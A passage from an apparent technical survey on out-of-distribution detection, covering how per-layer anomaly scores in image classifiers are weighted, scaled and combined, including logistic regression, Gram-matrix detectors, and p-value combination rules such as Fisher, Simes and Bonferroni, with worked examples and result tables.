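Linear discriminant analysis uses the same result, estimating the means and covariance and inserting them into the formula. *Exponential Family Discriminant Analysis* (2026) explains that logistic regression instead fits the linear form directly. In this model, ID data alone determine $m$ and $S$. The validation outliers contribute only $\delta$, but they strongly influence the weights because a different kind of outlier would give a different $\delta$.

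The model is only an approximation, because squared distances cannot be negative and tend to have a long upper tail. Kamoi and Kobayashi also found that outliers vary more than ID data even in directions where ID data barely vary, so the two groups' scores probably do not share a covariance. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) notes that Gaussian scores are sufficient but not necessary for linear log-odds, so logistic regression can still work. If the scores are Gaussian with different covariances, the linear combination with the highest AUROC has weights $(S_{\text{ID}}+S_{\text{out}})^{-1}\delta$, according to a theorem cited in *AucPR*, a paper on predicting disease from many biological markers. These weights depend on the spread of the outliers as well as on $\delta$.

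Efron showed in 1975 that logistic regression is less efficient than discriminant analysis when the Gaussian model holds, as *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks* (2018) recounts. This lower efficiency should matter little with five weights and 2,000 images.

### Why a layer can receive a negative weight

A negative weight can be the best choice when layer scores are correlated, even though every score is designed to rise for anomalous inputs. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a minimal example, in which one measurement is a signal plus a disturbance and a second is the disturbance alone. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly. Statisticians call the second measurement a suppressor. In a detector, the disturbance might be visual clutter that raises the scores of ordinary images at two layers.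 If outliers raise only the first layer's score, subtracting some of the second layer's score removes part of the clutter's effect.

For two layers with variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, the formula gives

$$w_1=\frac{\delta_1-\rho\,\delta_2}{1-\rho^2},\qquad w_2=\frac{\delta_2-\rho\,\delta_1}{1-\rho^2}$$

The second weight is negative whenever $\delta_2<\rho\,\delta_1$, even if the second layer detects outliers well. For example, if the correlation is 0.8 and outliers raise the first score by 3 and the second by 2, the second layer has an AUROC of 92% by itself but receives a negative weight.

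Negative weights are risky if the outliers change. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 and the validation outliers raise only the first score, by 3. The learned weights are then 4 and −2. The table compares the detection rates of these weights and two simpler rules at a 5% false alarm rate, when outliers raise the first score, the second or both by 3.

| Weights | First rises | Second rises | Both rise |
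|---|---|---|---|
| Learned (4, −2) | 97% | Under 0.1% | 53% |
| First layer only (1, 0) | 91% | 5% | 91% |
| Equal (1, 1) | 53% | 53% | 97% |

The learned weights are the best possible for the outliers used to learn them, but on outliers that raise only the second score, a detector with these weights catches far fewer than the 5% that random flagging would catch.

Lee and colleagues argue that learned weights protect the ensemble from poor layers, because unhelpful layers would receive weights near zero. In the model, this holds for a layer whose scores are uncorrelated with those of the other layers. In the example just given, however, the second layer carries no signal and still receives a weight half as large as the first layer's. A useful layer can also receive a weight of zero. If outliers raised the second score by 1.5, that layer alone would detect 44% of them, but its weight would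 be exactly zero because the first layer already supplies the same information. A weight near zero therefore doesn't show that a layer is useless for detecting the validation outliers, and it is no evidence about other kinds of outliers.

Strong correlation also makes the weights sensitive to small changes in $\delta$. In the two-layer model with a correlation of 0.95, a change of 0.1 in $\delta_1-\delta_2$ changes the difference between the weights by 2. Sampling error in $\delta_1-\delta_2$ is only about 0.014 with 1,000 images in each group, but switching to another kind of outlier could easily change $\delta_1-\delta_2$ by much more than 0.1. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) applies a similar method to text, using linear regression on Mahalanobis scores from several layers to predict the quality of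 a generated answer, and notes that highly correlated scores can make linear models overfit.

### Variants with other layer scores

Several later detectors keep the logistic regression and change its inputs. Zisselman and Tamar (2020), in *Deep Residual Flow for Out of Distribution Detection*, replace the Gaussian at each layer, since they see no reason for activations in the middle of a network to follow one exactly. Their detector, ResFlow, uses a normalizing flow, an invertible function $f$ trained to turn the activations $z$ into standard Gaussian noise. The density of the activations is then

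$$\log p(z)=\log \mathcal N\big(f(z);0,I\big)+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f(z)}{\partial z}\right|$$

Zisselman and Tamar prove that fitting a linear $f$ is equivalent to fitting a Gaussian. They start from that solution and add ten nonlinear blocks that initially leave their input unchanged, so training begins at the Mahalanobis detector's performance and adjusts the density from there. They train one flow per class per layer, then fit the layer weights on 1,000 ID images and 1,000 outliers.

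On a CIFAR-100 ResNet, with nudging in both methods, ResFlow raised the detection rate from 90.8% to 94.6% for TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, and from 90.9% to 96.2% for LSUN, a set of scenes. For house numbers, the rate rose only from 92.0% to 93.0%. The first layer alone had an AUROC of 97.0% on TinyImageNet with the Gaussian and 98.4% with the flow, so part of the gain does not depend on the weights. The full Gaussian ensemble had 98.2%, only slightly more than its first layer, so much of the regression's effect in this case came from finding the layer that worked.

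Gomes and colleagues' detector, Igeood, uses the Fisher–Rao distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are along the shortest path through a family of distributions. Igeood treats the channels of each layer as independent Gaussians. For two Gaussians with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means $\Delta$ apart, the distance is $2\sqrt2\,\operatorname{arsinh}\big(|\Delta|/(2\sqrt2\,\sigma)\big)$. A single extreme channel has less influence on this distance than on a Mahalanobis distance with independent channels. For example, a channel 10 standard deviations from the class mean adds 100 to the squared Mahalanobis distance but only about 31 to the squared Fisher–Rao distance.

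The regression also receives a score from the network's output. A version called Igeood+ adds, at each layer, a distance to the validation outliers. Its detection rate averaged 92.9% across two networks and three ID datasets, compared with 81.1% for Lee and colleagues' ensemble. This comparison favours Igeood+ because it learns the outliers' means and spreads as well as the layer weights. When Gomes and colleagues dropped the outlier distances and tuned both methods on adversarial images, Igeood averaged 79.5% and the ensemble 77.0%, and Igeood was ahead in only three of the six settings.

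Craighero and colleagues combined three kinds of score to detect adversarial examples. At each layer they computed a Mahalanobis distance, a local intrinsic dimensionality and the output of a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal data. On a DenseNet, this gave the regression 12 inputs from four layers. When they fitted the regression to the same type of attack used to test it, the combined detector beat or tied all three single-score detectors in 22 of 24 settings.

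The combination was less reliable against unfamiliar attacks. Craighero and colleagues fitted all the detectors to a one-step attack on a CIFAR-100 DenseNet and tested them on an attack that takes many small steps. The combination's AUROC was 60.3%, compared with 99.5% when they fitted it to the second attack. The Mahalanobis detector alone had 98.1% and the support vector machine 95.8%, but local intrinsic dimensionality had 31.5%, which is worse than chance and probably lowered the combination's score. The best single layer was a middle layer for the first attack and the last layer for the second. They concluded that choosing weights may be infeasible when the attack is unknown, and suggested averaging, voting or statistical tests instead.

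## How are layer scores put on one scale without outlier data?

Logistic regression can correct for differences in scale while it fits the layer weights. A designer who has no validation outliers, or does not trust them, must set the scales from in-distribution data and merge the scores by a fixed rule. Some detectors skip the scaling. *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (Park, Hong and colleagues, 2021) tries to detect gradual changes in attributes such as the age of people in photographs or the brightness of X-rays. It avoids fitted weights because these can bias a detector towards the validation outliers. It uses two simple versions of the Mahalanobis detector. One uses only the last hidden layer, and the other sums the distances from all layers with equal weights. Because the second version doesn't scale the distances, equal weights don't give the layers equal influence.

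### Why raw scores cannot simply be added

Suppose a layer has $d$ channels and its ID activations are Gaussian. The squared Mahalanobis distance of an ID input from its class mean is then a sum of $d$ squared standard normal variables. Each square has mean 1 and variance 2, so the squared distance has mean $d$ and variance $2d$.

If two independent layers have 64 and 512 channels, the narrow layer's score has mean 64 and standard deviation $\sqrt{128}\approx 11.3$, and the wide layer's has mean 512 and standard deviation $\sqrt{1024}=32$. Their sum has standard deviation $\sqrt{1152}\approx 33.9$. An outlier that adds 40 to the narrow layer's score raises that score by 3.5 standard deviations, but the wide layer's ordinary variation hides the increase in the sum, where it is only 40/33.9 = 1.2 standard deviations.

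Standardising means subtracting each layer's ID mean and dividing by its ID standard deviation. The same outlier then adds 3.5 to a sum whose standard deviation is $\sqrt2$, so it lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the ID mean. At a 5% false alarm rate, standardising raises the detection rate from about 32% to about 80%.

Dividing each score by the number of channels also gives the layers equal means, but it overcorrects. The standard deviation becomes $\sqrt{2/d}$, which is 0.18 for the narrow layer and 0.06 for the wide one, so the narrow layer now dominates the combined score. The table adds a second outlier, which raises only the wide layer's score, by 113, which is also 3.5 standard deviations for that layer. Each entry shows how many standard deviations an outlier raises the combined score.

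| Scaling | Outlier in the narrow layer | Outlier in the wide layer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| Division by number of channels | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| Standardisation | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The best way to scale the scores depends on how outliers affect each layer. If the layers are independent, the best weight for a layer's score is the average shift an outlier causes in that score divided by the score's variance, which is $2d$ here. A raw sum is therefore best if the shift grows in proportion to $d$, as it would if the outlier disturbed every channel equally. Dividing by $d$ is best if the shift is the same at every layer, and standardising is best if it grows with $\sqrt d$. Without outlier data, a designer can't check which of these assumptions is right. Standardising at least treats equally unusual outliers alike, whichever layer they appear in.

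### Setting the scale from ID data

Dividing each layer's score by its number of channels, as Hong and colleagues do for chest X-rays, requires no data, but it only makes sense for scores that grow with the number of channels in a known way. Dividing by the mean score on ID data works for any positive score. For the Mahalanobis distance of Gaussian data, the two methods give nearly the same result because the mean is close to the number of channels $d$, and both are biased towards narrow layers.

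Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, standardise each layer. They work with generative models, which learn to assign a probability to an image, and their layer score measures how much a layer's weights would have to change if the image joined the training data. If $g$ is the gradient of the image's log-probability with respect to the layer's weights, and $F$ is the average of $gg^{\top}$ over ID data, the score is

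$$s_\ell(x)=g^{\top}F^{-1}g$$

On the data used to compute $F$, the average of this score is exactly the number of weights in the layer. Choi and colleagues rule out simply adding the layer scores because their sizes can be very different. In one of their models, the first two layers have 3,072 and 131,072 weights.

*No Shifted Augmentations (NSA)* (Yousef, Ackermann and colleagues, 2022) rescales each layer's scores so that the lowest training score becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then adds the scores across layers. The drawback is that two extreme training images set each layer's scale. If one strange image has a very high score at some layer, it stretches that layer's range and reduces the layer's influence on every later decision.

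That could be a serious problem in their experiments, some of which mix outliers into the training data. They trained networks without labels on one class of images and treated the other classes as outliers. Adding the layers raised the AUROC of three networks by 0.8 to 1.4 points with clean CIFAR-10 data and by 2.2 to 6.9 points with 10% contamination. So the range scaling didn't fail, though part of the gain may come from the scores themselves, because the combined detector can use two at each layer, including one that is especially robust to contamination.

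A designer can also scale the activations instead of the scores. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection*, standardise every channel before fitting a one-class support vector machine at each layer. They note that this only reduces the differences in scale. Their layer score is

$$s_\ell(x)=\rho_\ell-\sum_i \alpha_{\ell,i}\,\exp\!\big(-\gamma_\ell\lVert z_\ell(x)-z_\ell(x_i)\rVert^2\big)$$

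where $z_\ell$ is the vector of standardised activations, the sum runs over training images, and $\rho_\ell$ is an offset learned for that layer. The exponentials vanish for an input far from all training images, so its score approaches $\rho_\ell$ but can't exceed it. Two layers at which an input is equally extreme can therefore still give it different scores.

A held-out calibration set is safer than the training images for scaling layer scores, because a covariance matrix fitted to a set of images makes those same images look too normal. With 5,000 training images in ten classes and 512 channels, the squared Mahalanobis distance averages 512 on the training images but about 570 on new Gaussian inputs, a difference of nearly two standard deviations. If the layer scores are summed, an error in one layer's mean adds the same constant to every input's total and leaves the ranking unchanged.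 The error does affect a maximum, because it shifts that layer's scores relative to those of the other layers.

All these methods match at most the mean and spread of the layer scores, but two scores with the same mean and spread can have different tails. For example, a squared Mahalanobis distance over 8 Gaussian channels is more than three standard deviations above its mean for 1.0% of ID inputs, compared with 0.13% for a normally distributed score. Rank-based scaling, which converts each score to a layer p-value, also removes this difference.

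### The Gram-matrix detector

Sastry and Oore built a detector around per-layer scaling. For each layer, they arrange the activations in a matrix $F_\ell$ with one row per channel and one column per position in the image. Each entry of the Gram matrix $F_\ell F_\ell^{\top}$ corresponds to a pair of channels and sums the product of their activations over all positions, so it is large when both channels are strongly active in the same places.

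They also compute higher-order versions, for $p$ from 1 to 10, in which the powers and roots apply to each entry separately:

$$G_\ell^{(p)}=\Big(F_\ell^{\,p}\,\big(F_\ell^{\,p}\big)^{\top}\Big)^{1/p}$$

A higher order gives more weight to strong activations. Suppose two channels both have activation 4 at one position and 0 elsewhere. Their entry is 16 at both order 1 and order 10. If both channels instead have activation 0.4 at a hundred positions, the entry is still 16 at order 1, but only about 0.25 at order 10. Sastry and Oore added the higher orders after finding that an outlier with many tiny activations could have normal-looking entries.

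The rest of the method has four steps:

1. For each class, take the training images that the network assigns to that class and record the minimum and maximum of every entry, at every layer and order.
2. For a new image, find the predicted class and compare each entry $v$ with the range recorded for that class:

$$\mathrm{dev}(v)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \min\le v\le\max\\[2pt] (\min-v)/|\min| & \text{if } v<\min\\[2pt] (v-\max)/|\max| & \text{if } v>\max\end{cases}$$

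3. Add the deviations of all entries and orders at a layer to get the layer deviation $D_\ell(x)$.
4. Divide each layer deviation by its average on held-out ID images and add the results:

$$D(x)=\sum_\ell \frac{D_\ell(x)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{held-out}}[D_\ell]}$$

If the recorded range is 20 to 50, for example, an entry of 35 has a deviation of 0, an entry of 60 has a deviation of 10/50 = 0.2, and an entry of 15 has a deviation of 5/20 = 0.25. Because the ranges depend on the predicted class, the detector can flag an image whose activations would be normal for some other class.

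The averages in the last step have to come from held-out images. Every training image lies inside the ranges by construction, so its deviation is zero, and an average of zero can't be used as a divisor. Sastry and Oore use a random 10% of the ID test images and apply the same averages to every class. They repeat each experiment with ten random selections.

The full matrix for a layer with 512 channels has 131,328 distinct entries at each order. Sastry and Oore found that replacing these entries with the 512 row sums changed the results by less than half a percentage point. Their main results use the row sums.

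Across 24 combinations of network, ID data and outliers, they also measured an average detection rate at 5% false alarms of 95.7% with scaled layers and 90.4% with a plain sum. But almost all of this gain came from one of the six networks, a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, whose results are in the first four rows of the table of detection rates.

| Network and ID data | Outliers | Scaled sum | Plain sum |
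|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | LSUN scenes | 97.0% | 62.4% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | iSUN scenes | 95.1% | 65.4% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 95.1% | 66.6% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 81.4% | 55.6% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | LSUN scenes | 97.3% | 96.8% |
| DenseNet, house numbers | CIFAR-10 | 80.2% | 84.7% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 32.8% | 42.2% |

On the other five networks, scaling improved the average by only about half a point. Scaling made detection worse on the near-OOD test in the last row, which is not included in the average.

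A likely explanation is that scaling gives more influence to early layers, which have fewer channels in a ResNet. Sastry and Oore found that early blocks separated outliers from ID data much better than late ones, with a larger gap for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10. A plain sum would therefore let the wide, less useful late layers dominate. CIFAR-100 images differ from CIFAR-10 images more in content than in texture, so extra weight on the early layers would hurt detection in the last row.

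Early layers may be useful partly because of how researchers prepared the outliers. Wang and colleagues point out that the common way of shrinking large photographs to CIFAR size leaves jagged artefacts that make outliers easy to detect. Sastry and Oore used a widely shared collection of shrunken photographs. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, their detector caught 99.6% of the shrunken LSUN scenes but 89.8% of the cropped ones, which would not have the same artefacts.

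Scaling can also hurt with a different layer score. Sastry and Oore tried scoring each entry by its distance from its mean, in units of its variance, instead of its distance outside the range. With a CIFAR-100 DenseNet and iSUN scenes as outliers, the plain sum of these scores detected 95.8% of the outliers and the scaled sum detected 88.5%. This fits the earlier point that scaling helps only if it puts weight on the layers where the outliers stand out.

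### Sum, maximum or something in between

Once the layers share a scale, the simplest rules are to add the scores or take the largest. Choi and colleagues' detector, ROSE, uses a formula that covers the maximum and several intermediate rules. If $\hat s(x)$ is the vector of standardised layer scores, then

$$\mathrm{ROSE}(x)=\big\lVert \max\big(0,\ \hat s(x)+\beta\big)\big\rVert_p=\Big(\sum_\ell \max\big(0,\ \hat s_\ell(x)+\beta_\ell\big)^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

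Clipping at zero stops a layer that looks unusually normal from cancelling an alarm at another. For example, standardised scores of 4, −1, −1 and −1 add up to 1 without clipping and 4 with it. The exponent $p$ determines how much the largest score dominates. With $p=1$ the rule is a clipped sum, and as $p$ grows it approaches the maximum. The offsets $\beta_\ell$ set the level at which each layer starts to count.

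In their experiments, Choi and colleagues set every $\beta_\ell$ to zero and $p$ to infinity, so ROSE reduces to the largest standardised score, or to zero if every layer's score is below its ID mean.

The model below shows how the rules differ. It has nine independent layers with normally distributed, standardised scores. One type of outlier raises a single layer's score by 3 standard deviations, and the other raises every layer's score by 1. The table gives detection rates at a 5% false alarm rate.

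| Rule | One layer rises by 3 | All nine rise by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 26% | 91% |
| Clipped norm, $p=2$ | 62% | 80% |
| Maximum | 69% | 44% |

The sum works better when many layers shift slightly, and the maximum works better when one layer has a strong signal. With the maximum, however, each extra layer gives an ID input another chance to score high by chance. With nine layers, the threshold must rise from 1.6 to 2.5 standard deviations to keep false alarms at 5%. The clipped norm with $p=2$ is never the best of the three here, but it is always close, which is useful when the type of outlier is unknown.

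Correlation between layers weakens the case for the sum. If every pair of layers has a correlation of 0.5, the sum detects only 38% of the outliers that shift all layers, compared with about a third for the maximum. For outliers that shift one layer, the sum's detection rate falls to 12%, while the maximum's stays at around 70%. But the maximum is more sensitive to differences in the score tails. A layer with a long ID tail produces most of the false alarms, which raises the threshold for all the other layers.

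Wang and colleagues' detector uses the maximum of the layer scores. They fitted it on ID data, fine-tuned the classifier along with it, and set the kernel widths $\gamma_\ell$ with artificial outliers made from ID activations. On a VGG16 network trained on CIFAR-10, they attached a one-class model to each of 13 layers. Of the outliers that the detector found, the last two models caught most of the scenes and TinyImageNet photographs, and the first seven caught most of the house numbers, textures and single-colour images. With all five types of outlier mixed, the maximum had an AUROC of 93.7%, compared with 91.6% for the best single layer. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, the figures were 85.3% and 83.7%.

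The trade-off is visible in the results for individual outlier sets. Across six combinations of three networks and two ID datasets, the maximum had a higher AUROC than the highest class probability in all six for both house numbers and textures, but a lower one in five of the six for LSUN scenes. On a CIFAR-10 DenseNet, using the maximum instead of the class probability raised the AUROC from 89.0% to 97.8% for house numbers but lowered it from 92.1% to 84.4% for scenes. False alarms from the early layers may explain part of the loss on scenes, but a one-class model at the last layer may also be weaker than the class probabilities on such images.

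These experiments don't show whether the maximum works better than a sum. Wang and colleagues report that the maximum did better than fixed thresholds for the separate layers, but they compute the sum only as a sign that the layers disagree. The sum still seems to have separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 images well, since it was negative for 99.78% of the CIFAR-10 images and positive on average for the house numbers.

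Using a maximum doesn't remove the need to choose layers. Choi and colleagues tested ROSE on Glow, a generative model built from invertible steps. For a model trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, using only the invertible convolutions gave an AUROC of 88.5% on a mixture of outliers, compared with 85.7% for all the convolutions. But using all the convolutions was better for detecting handwritten digits, with an AUROC of 73.3% compared with 56.2%.

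### Prototype Fusion and the choice of weights

Another way to avoid differences in scale is to use a score with fixed limits. In *Prototype Fusion*, Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues (2026) use cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two vectors and always lies between −1 and 1. At each layer, they average-pool the activations and rescale the resulting vector to length one. To get a prototype for each class, they average these vectors over that class's images in a labelled ID calibration set and rescale the average to length one.

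A new image's match at a layer, $m_\ell(x)$, is its cosine similarity to the closest prototype. The anomaly score is one minus a weighted average of the matches:

$$\mathrm{score}(x)=1-\frac{\sum_\ell w_\ell\,m_\ell(x)}{\sum_\ell w_\ell}$$

If the matches at three layers are 0.98, 0.95 and 0.90 and the weights are equal, the score is about 0.06. Fixed limits don't guarantee that layers have equal influence, because layers where the matches vary more have more effect on the average. On a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, Gul and colleagues found that ID images had matches close to 1 at each of the last three stages, while outliers had matches mostly between 0.75 and 0.90, which fell with depth.

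The formula allows any positive weights, but Gul and colleagues use equal weights in all their main experiments. They use no outliers to build the prototypes or fit the weights. They did compare equal weights with three alternatives that favoured the earliest, middle or deepest of the three stages, and equal weights worked best on every ID dataset.

That comparison used detection performance, which requires outliers to measure, and Gul and colleagues describe no separate validation outliers for it. They also used outlier results to study how many ID images the prototypes need. The method is therefore not entirely independent of outliers, but the risk of overfitting is small because equal weights are the natural default and choosing among four simple options leaves much less room to fit particular outliers than fitting a regression does.

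Gul and colleagues list an average AUROC of 88.9% for Prototype Fusion over two outlier sets, using a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100. This is almost level with the best competing method. But their figures for the two sets, 67.6% for CIFAR-10 and 96.3% for house numbers, average 82.0%. With the other methods' averages also recomputed, three of them score higher. Prototype Fusion's weak result on CIFAR-10, where scoring by the highest class probability gave an AUROC of 75.7%, resembles the Gram detector's difficulty with near-OOD images.

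## How are p-values from different layers combined?

A designer who converts layer scores to p-values can combine them using rules that statisticians developed for combining the results of several tests. With suitable calibration data, such a rule can guarantee a limit on false alarms. However, the best-known rule assumes that the p-values are independent, and the layers of one network tend to give low p-values to the same ID inputs.

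### From a layer score to a layer p-value

A low layer p-value marks an unusual input, since it means that few ID inputs are as anomalous at that layer. A detector estimates the p-value from a calibration set of $n$ held-out ID inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$:

$$p_\ell(x)=\frac{1+\#\{j:\ s_\ell(x_j)\ge s_\ell(x)\}}{n+1}$$

Suppose 20 calibration inputs have the scores 1, 2, ..., 20. Three of them exceed 17.5, so a new input with that score has a p-value of (3 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.19. An input that scores 23 has a p-value of 1/21 = 0.048, the lowest possible with 20 calibration inputs. The 1 added to the numerator counts the new input itself. Without it, any input that scored above all the calibration inputs would have a p-value of zero, and the detector would flag it no matter how strict the threshold was.

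If the new input is in-distribution, its score is equally likely to have any of the $n+1$ ranks when sorted together with the $n$ calibration scores. The probability that its p-value is 5% or lower is therefore at most 5%, whatever the distribution of the scores.

This argument fails if the calibration images were also used to train the network or to estimate the layer's means and covariance, because those images tend to get lower anomaly scores than new ID images. In the earlier example with 5,000 training images and 512 channels, a threshold that flags 5% of the training images would flag more than half of new ID images. The problem would be worse with Sastry and Oore's Gram-matrix deviations. These are zero for every training image, so any new image with a nonzero deviation would get the lowest possible p-value.

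P-values also put different kinds of score on one scale. Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022) use them in *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* to combine two statistics of a generative model, one based on the probability the model assigns to an image and the other on the gradient of that probability.

### Fisher, Simes and Bonferroni

The simplest rule flags an input if any layer's p-value is below 5%. An ID input can then cause a false alarm at any layer. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multitesting-based Layer-wise Feature Fusion*, note that with $L$ independent layers, each tested at level $\alpha$, the overall false alarm rate is $1-(1-\alpha)^L$. At 5% per layer, this rate is 40% for ten layers and 92% for fifty.

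Three classical rules correct for the number of layers. Write $p_{(1)}\le\dots\le p_{(L)}$ for the layer p-values in increasing order. Bonferroni's rule multiplies the lowest by the number of layers, and caps the result at 1:

$$p_{\text{Bonferroni}}=L\,p_{(1)}$$

Simes's rule also considers the second lowest, the third lowest and so on, with a smaller multiplier each time:

$$p_{\text{Simes}}=\min_i\ \frac{L}{i}\,p_{(i)}$$

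The first term in this minimum is Bonferroni's value, so Simes's result is never higher.

Fisher's rule adds the logarithms of all the p-values:

$$F=-2\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\ln p_\ell$$

For an ID input with independent, uniformly distributed p-values, $F$ follows a chi-square distribution with $2L$ degrees of freedom. If $P$ is the product of the p-values, the combined p-value is

$$p_{\text{Fisher}}=P\sum_{k=0}^{L-1}\frac{(-\ln P)^k}{k!}$$

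The table applies the rules to two inputs, each with four layer p-values.

| Layer p-values | Fisher | Simes | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12 | 0.012 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 0.005, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.089 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Fisher's rule flags the first input because all four layers are somewhat unusual, although none reaches the 5% level alone. Simes's rule does not flag it. In the second input, one layer has strong evidence of an anomaly and the other three have none. Simes's and Bonferroni's rules flag this input, but Fisher's does not. As with the choice between a sum and a maximum of standardised scores, the choice of rule depends on how many layers an outlier disturbs.

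Bergamin and colleagues cite a 1971 proof that Fisher's rule is asymptotically optimal among ways of combining independent tests. This result applies in the long run, as evidence accumulates, and Fisher's rule isn't always the best for a particular outlier, as the second row of the table shows. With either Fisher's or Simes's rule, adding layers where an outlier looks normal weakens the test.

### Dependence between layers

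The p-values from different layers of the same network are not independent. Haroush and colleagues plotted the correlations between them in a ResNet and a DenseNet. Neighbouring layers and layers joined by skip connections were strongly correlated, and the correlations grew towards the end of the network. The correlations faded quickly with distance in the ResNet, but even distant layers were correlated in the DenseNet.

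Fisher's rule counts repeated evidence as new evidence, which raises the false alarm rate. As an extreme case, suppose four layers always give the same p-value, $p$. Fisher's statistic is then $-8\ln p$, and the chi-square threshold for a 5% test with four layers is 15.5. The detector flags every input with $p$ below $e^{-15.5/8}\approx 0.14$, so its false alarm rate is about 14%. With ten identical layers the rate would be 21%, and it approaches 37% as the number of layers grows.

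One remedy is to recalibrate the combined statistic. The detector computes $F$ for each held-out ID input. The final p-value for a test input is the share of held-out inputs with an equal or higher $F$, instead of a value from the chi-square distribution. This works for any way of combining the layers, but Haroush and colleagues point out that it needs ID data separate from the data used to estimate the earlier distributions.

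Recalibration restores the false alarm rate but does not add independent evidence. If the four layers nearly always agreed, p-values of 0.06, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 would give a recalibrated value of about 0.09, compared with 0.012 for independent layers. Dependence also increases the variance of $F$. For ID inputs, the variance is 16 with four independent layers and 64 with four identical ones, so an outlier has to raise $F$ further to stand out.

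The other remedy is to use a rule that holds under any dependence between the p-values. Bonferroni's rule qualifies because the probability that at least one of several events occurs never exceeds the sum of their probabilities. Simes's rule is exact for independent p-values and holds under some kinds of positive dependence, but *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) argues that scores computed from one input do not meet the required condition. The paper uses the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which multiplies Simes's combined p-value by $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1L$ for $L$ layers, or 2.08 for four layers.

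Vovk and Wang proved that doubling the average p-value is also valid under any dependence, and *p-DkNN* (Dziedzic, Rabanser and colleagues, 2022) uses this rule to combine layers. To see why the factor of two suffices, let $\bar p$ be the average and let $g(u)=\max(0,\,2-2u/\alpha)$. Because $g$ is convex, the average of the values $g(p_\ell)$ is at least $g(\bar p)$, which is at least 1 whenever $2\bar p\le\alpha$. If each p-value is uniformly distributed, each $g(p_\ell)$ has expected value $\alpha$, so their average does too, however the layers are related. The probability that $2\bar p\le\alpha$ therefore cannot exceed $\alpha$.

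The Cauchy combination test, one of the rules that Li and colleagues try, converts each p-value to $\tan\big((0.5-p_\ell)\pi\big)$, averages the results, and converts the average back to a p-value. For ID inputs, the converted values follow a Cauchy distribution, and so does their average, both when the layers are independent and when they are identical. For the two inputs in the table above, the rule gives combined p-values of 0.084 and 0.020. Its weakness is that p-values of 0.005 and 0.995 cancel exactly, so a layer where an outlier looks extremely normal can hide the evidence from another layer.

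This table shows the actual false alarm rates of nominal 5% tests on four layers.

| Rule | Independent layers | Identical layers |
|---|---|---|
| Any p-value below 5% | 18.5% | 5% |
| Fisher, chi-square threshold | 5% | 14% |
| Simes | 5% | 5% |
| Cauchy | 5% | 5% |
| Bonferroni | 4.9% | 1.25% |
| Simes with the correction | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Twice the average | Under 0.001% | 2.5% |

The method in the last row, twice the average p-value, protects against every kind of dependence, but one very low p-value has almost no effect on the result. The result is 0.18 for the first worked input and 0.90 for the second. When held-out ID data are available, recalibration usually seems better because it adapts to whatever dependence the layers have.

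### MaSF: maximum, Simes, Fisher

Haroush and colleagues built their detector, MaSF, from these parts. It is named after its three ways of reducing many numbers to one: a maximum over positions, Simes's rule over channels and Fisher's rule over layers. It uses every convolutional and fully connected layer.

1. For each channel, take the largest activation at any position in the image.
2. Compare this maximum with those of training images from the class the network predicts. The channel's p-value is the smaller of two shares, that of images with a maximum at least as high and that of images with one at least as low, so unusually weak activations count as well as strong ones.
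3. Combine the p-values of each layer's channels by Simes's rule.
4. Combine the layers by Fisher's rule.
5. Compare the result with that of held-out ID images from the same class to get the final p-value.

Adding the evidence from all channels would let wide layers dominate. Simes's rule accounts for the number of channels, so MaSF needs no separate calibration for each layer. Bonferroni's rule also accounts for it, but always returns 1 when a layer has more channels than the class has training images. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so the lowest possible channel p-value is about 1/500. In a layer with 512 channels, Bonferroni's rule multiplies the lowest p-value by 512 and caps the result at 1. Simes's rule can still give a value below 5%, for example when 21 channels have the lowest possible p-value. Haroush and colleagues attribute some of MaSF's weaker results on CIFAR-100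 to this shortage of images.

They chose the three reductions by trying eight combinations on a benchmark with two networks, three ID datasets and three outlier sets per ID dataset. The table gives the average detection rate at a 5% false alarm rate over the 18 tests, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Rules over layers and channels | Maximum over positions | Mean over positions |
|---|---|---|
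| Fisher over layers, Simes over channels | 96.4% (4.7) | 91.1% (8.6) |
| Fisher over both | 95.3% (4.9) | 89.8% (8.8) |
| Simes over both | 95.3% (5.9) | 87.9% (9.5) |
| Simes over layers, Fisher over channels | 90.1% (10.7) | 80.1% (14.3) |

Replacing the mean with the maximum raised the average by 5 to 10 points in every case. For combining layers, Fisher's rule always beat Simes's, by 1 to 10 points, which suggests that an outlier usually disturbs many layers. The best combination was chosen using results on test outliers, so its 96.4% may be slightly optimistic, but the runners-up are only about a point behind.

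Simes's rule was always better than Fisher's for combining p-values across channels. Haroush and colleagues suggest that either outliers disturb only a few channels, or the channels are so strongly correlated that Fisher's rule becomes too noisy. Another of their experiments favours the second explanation. When MaSF used a random 10% of each layer's channels, its average fell only from 96.4% to 95.2%. If the evidence were confined to a few channels, a random sample would usually have missed it.

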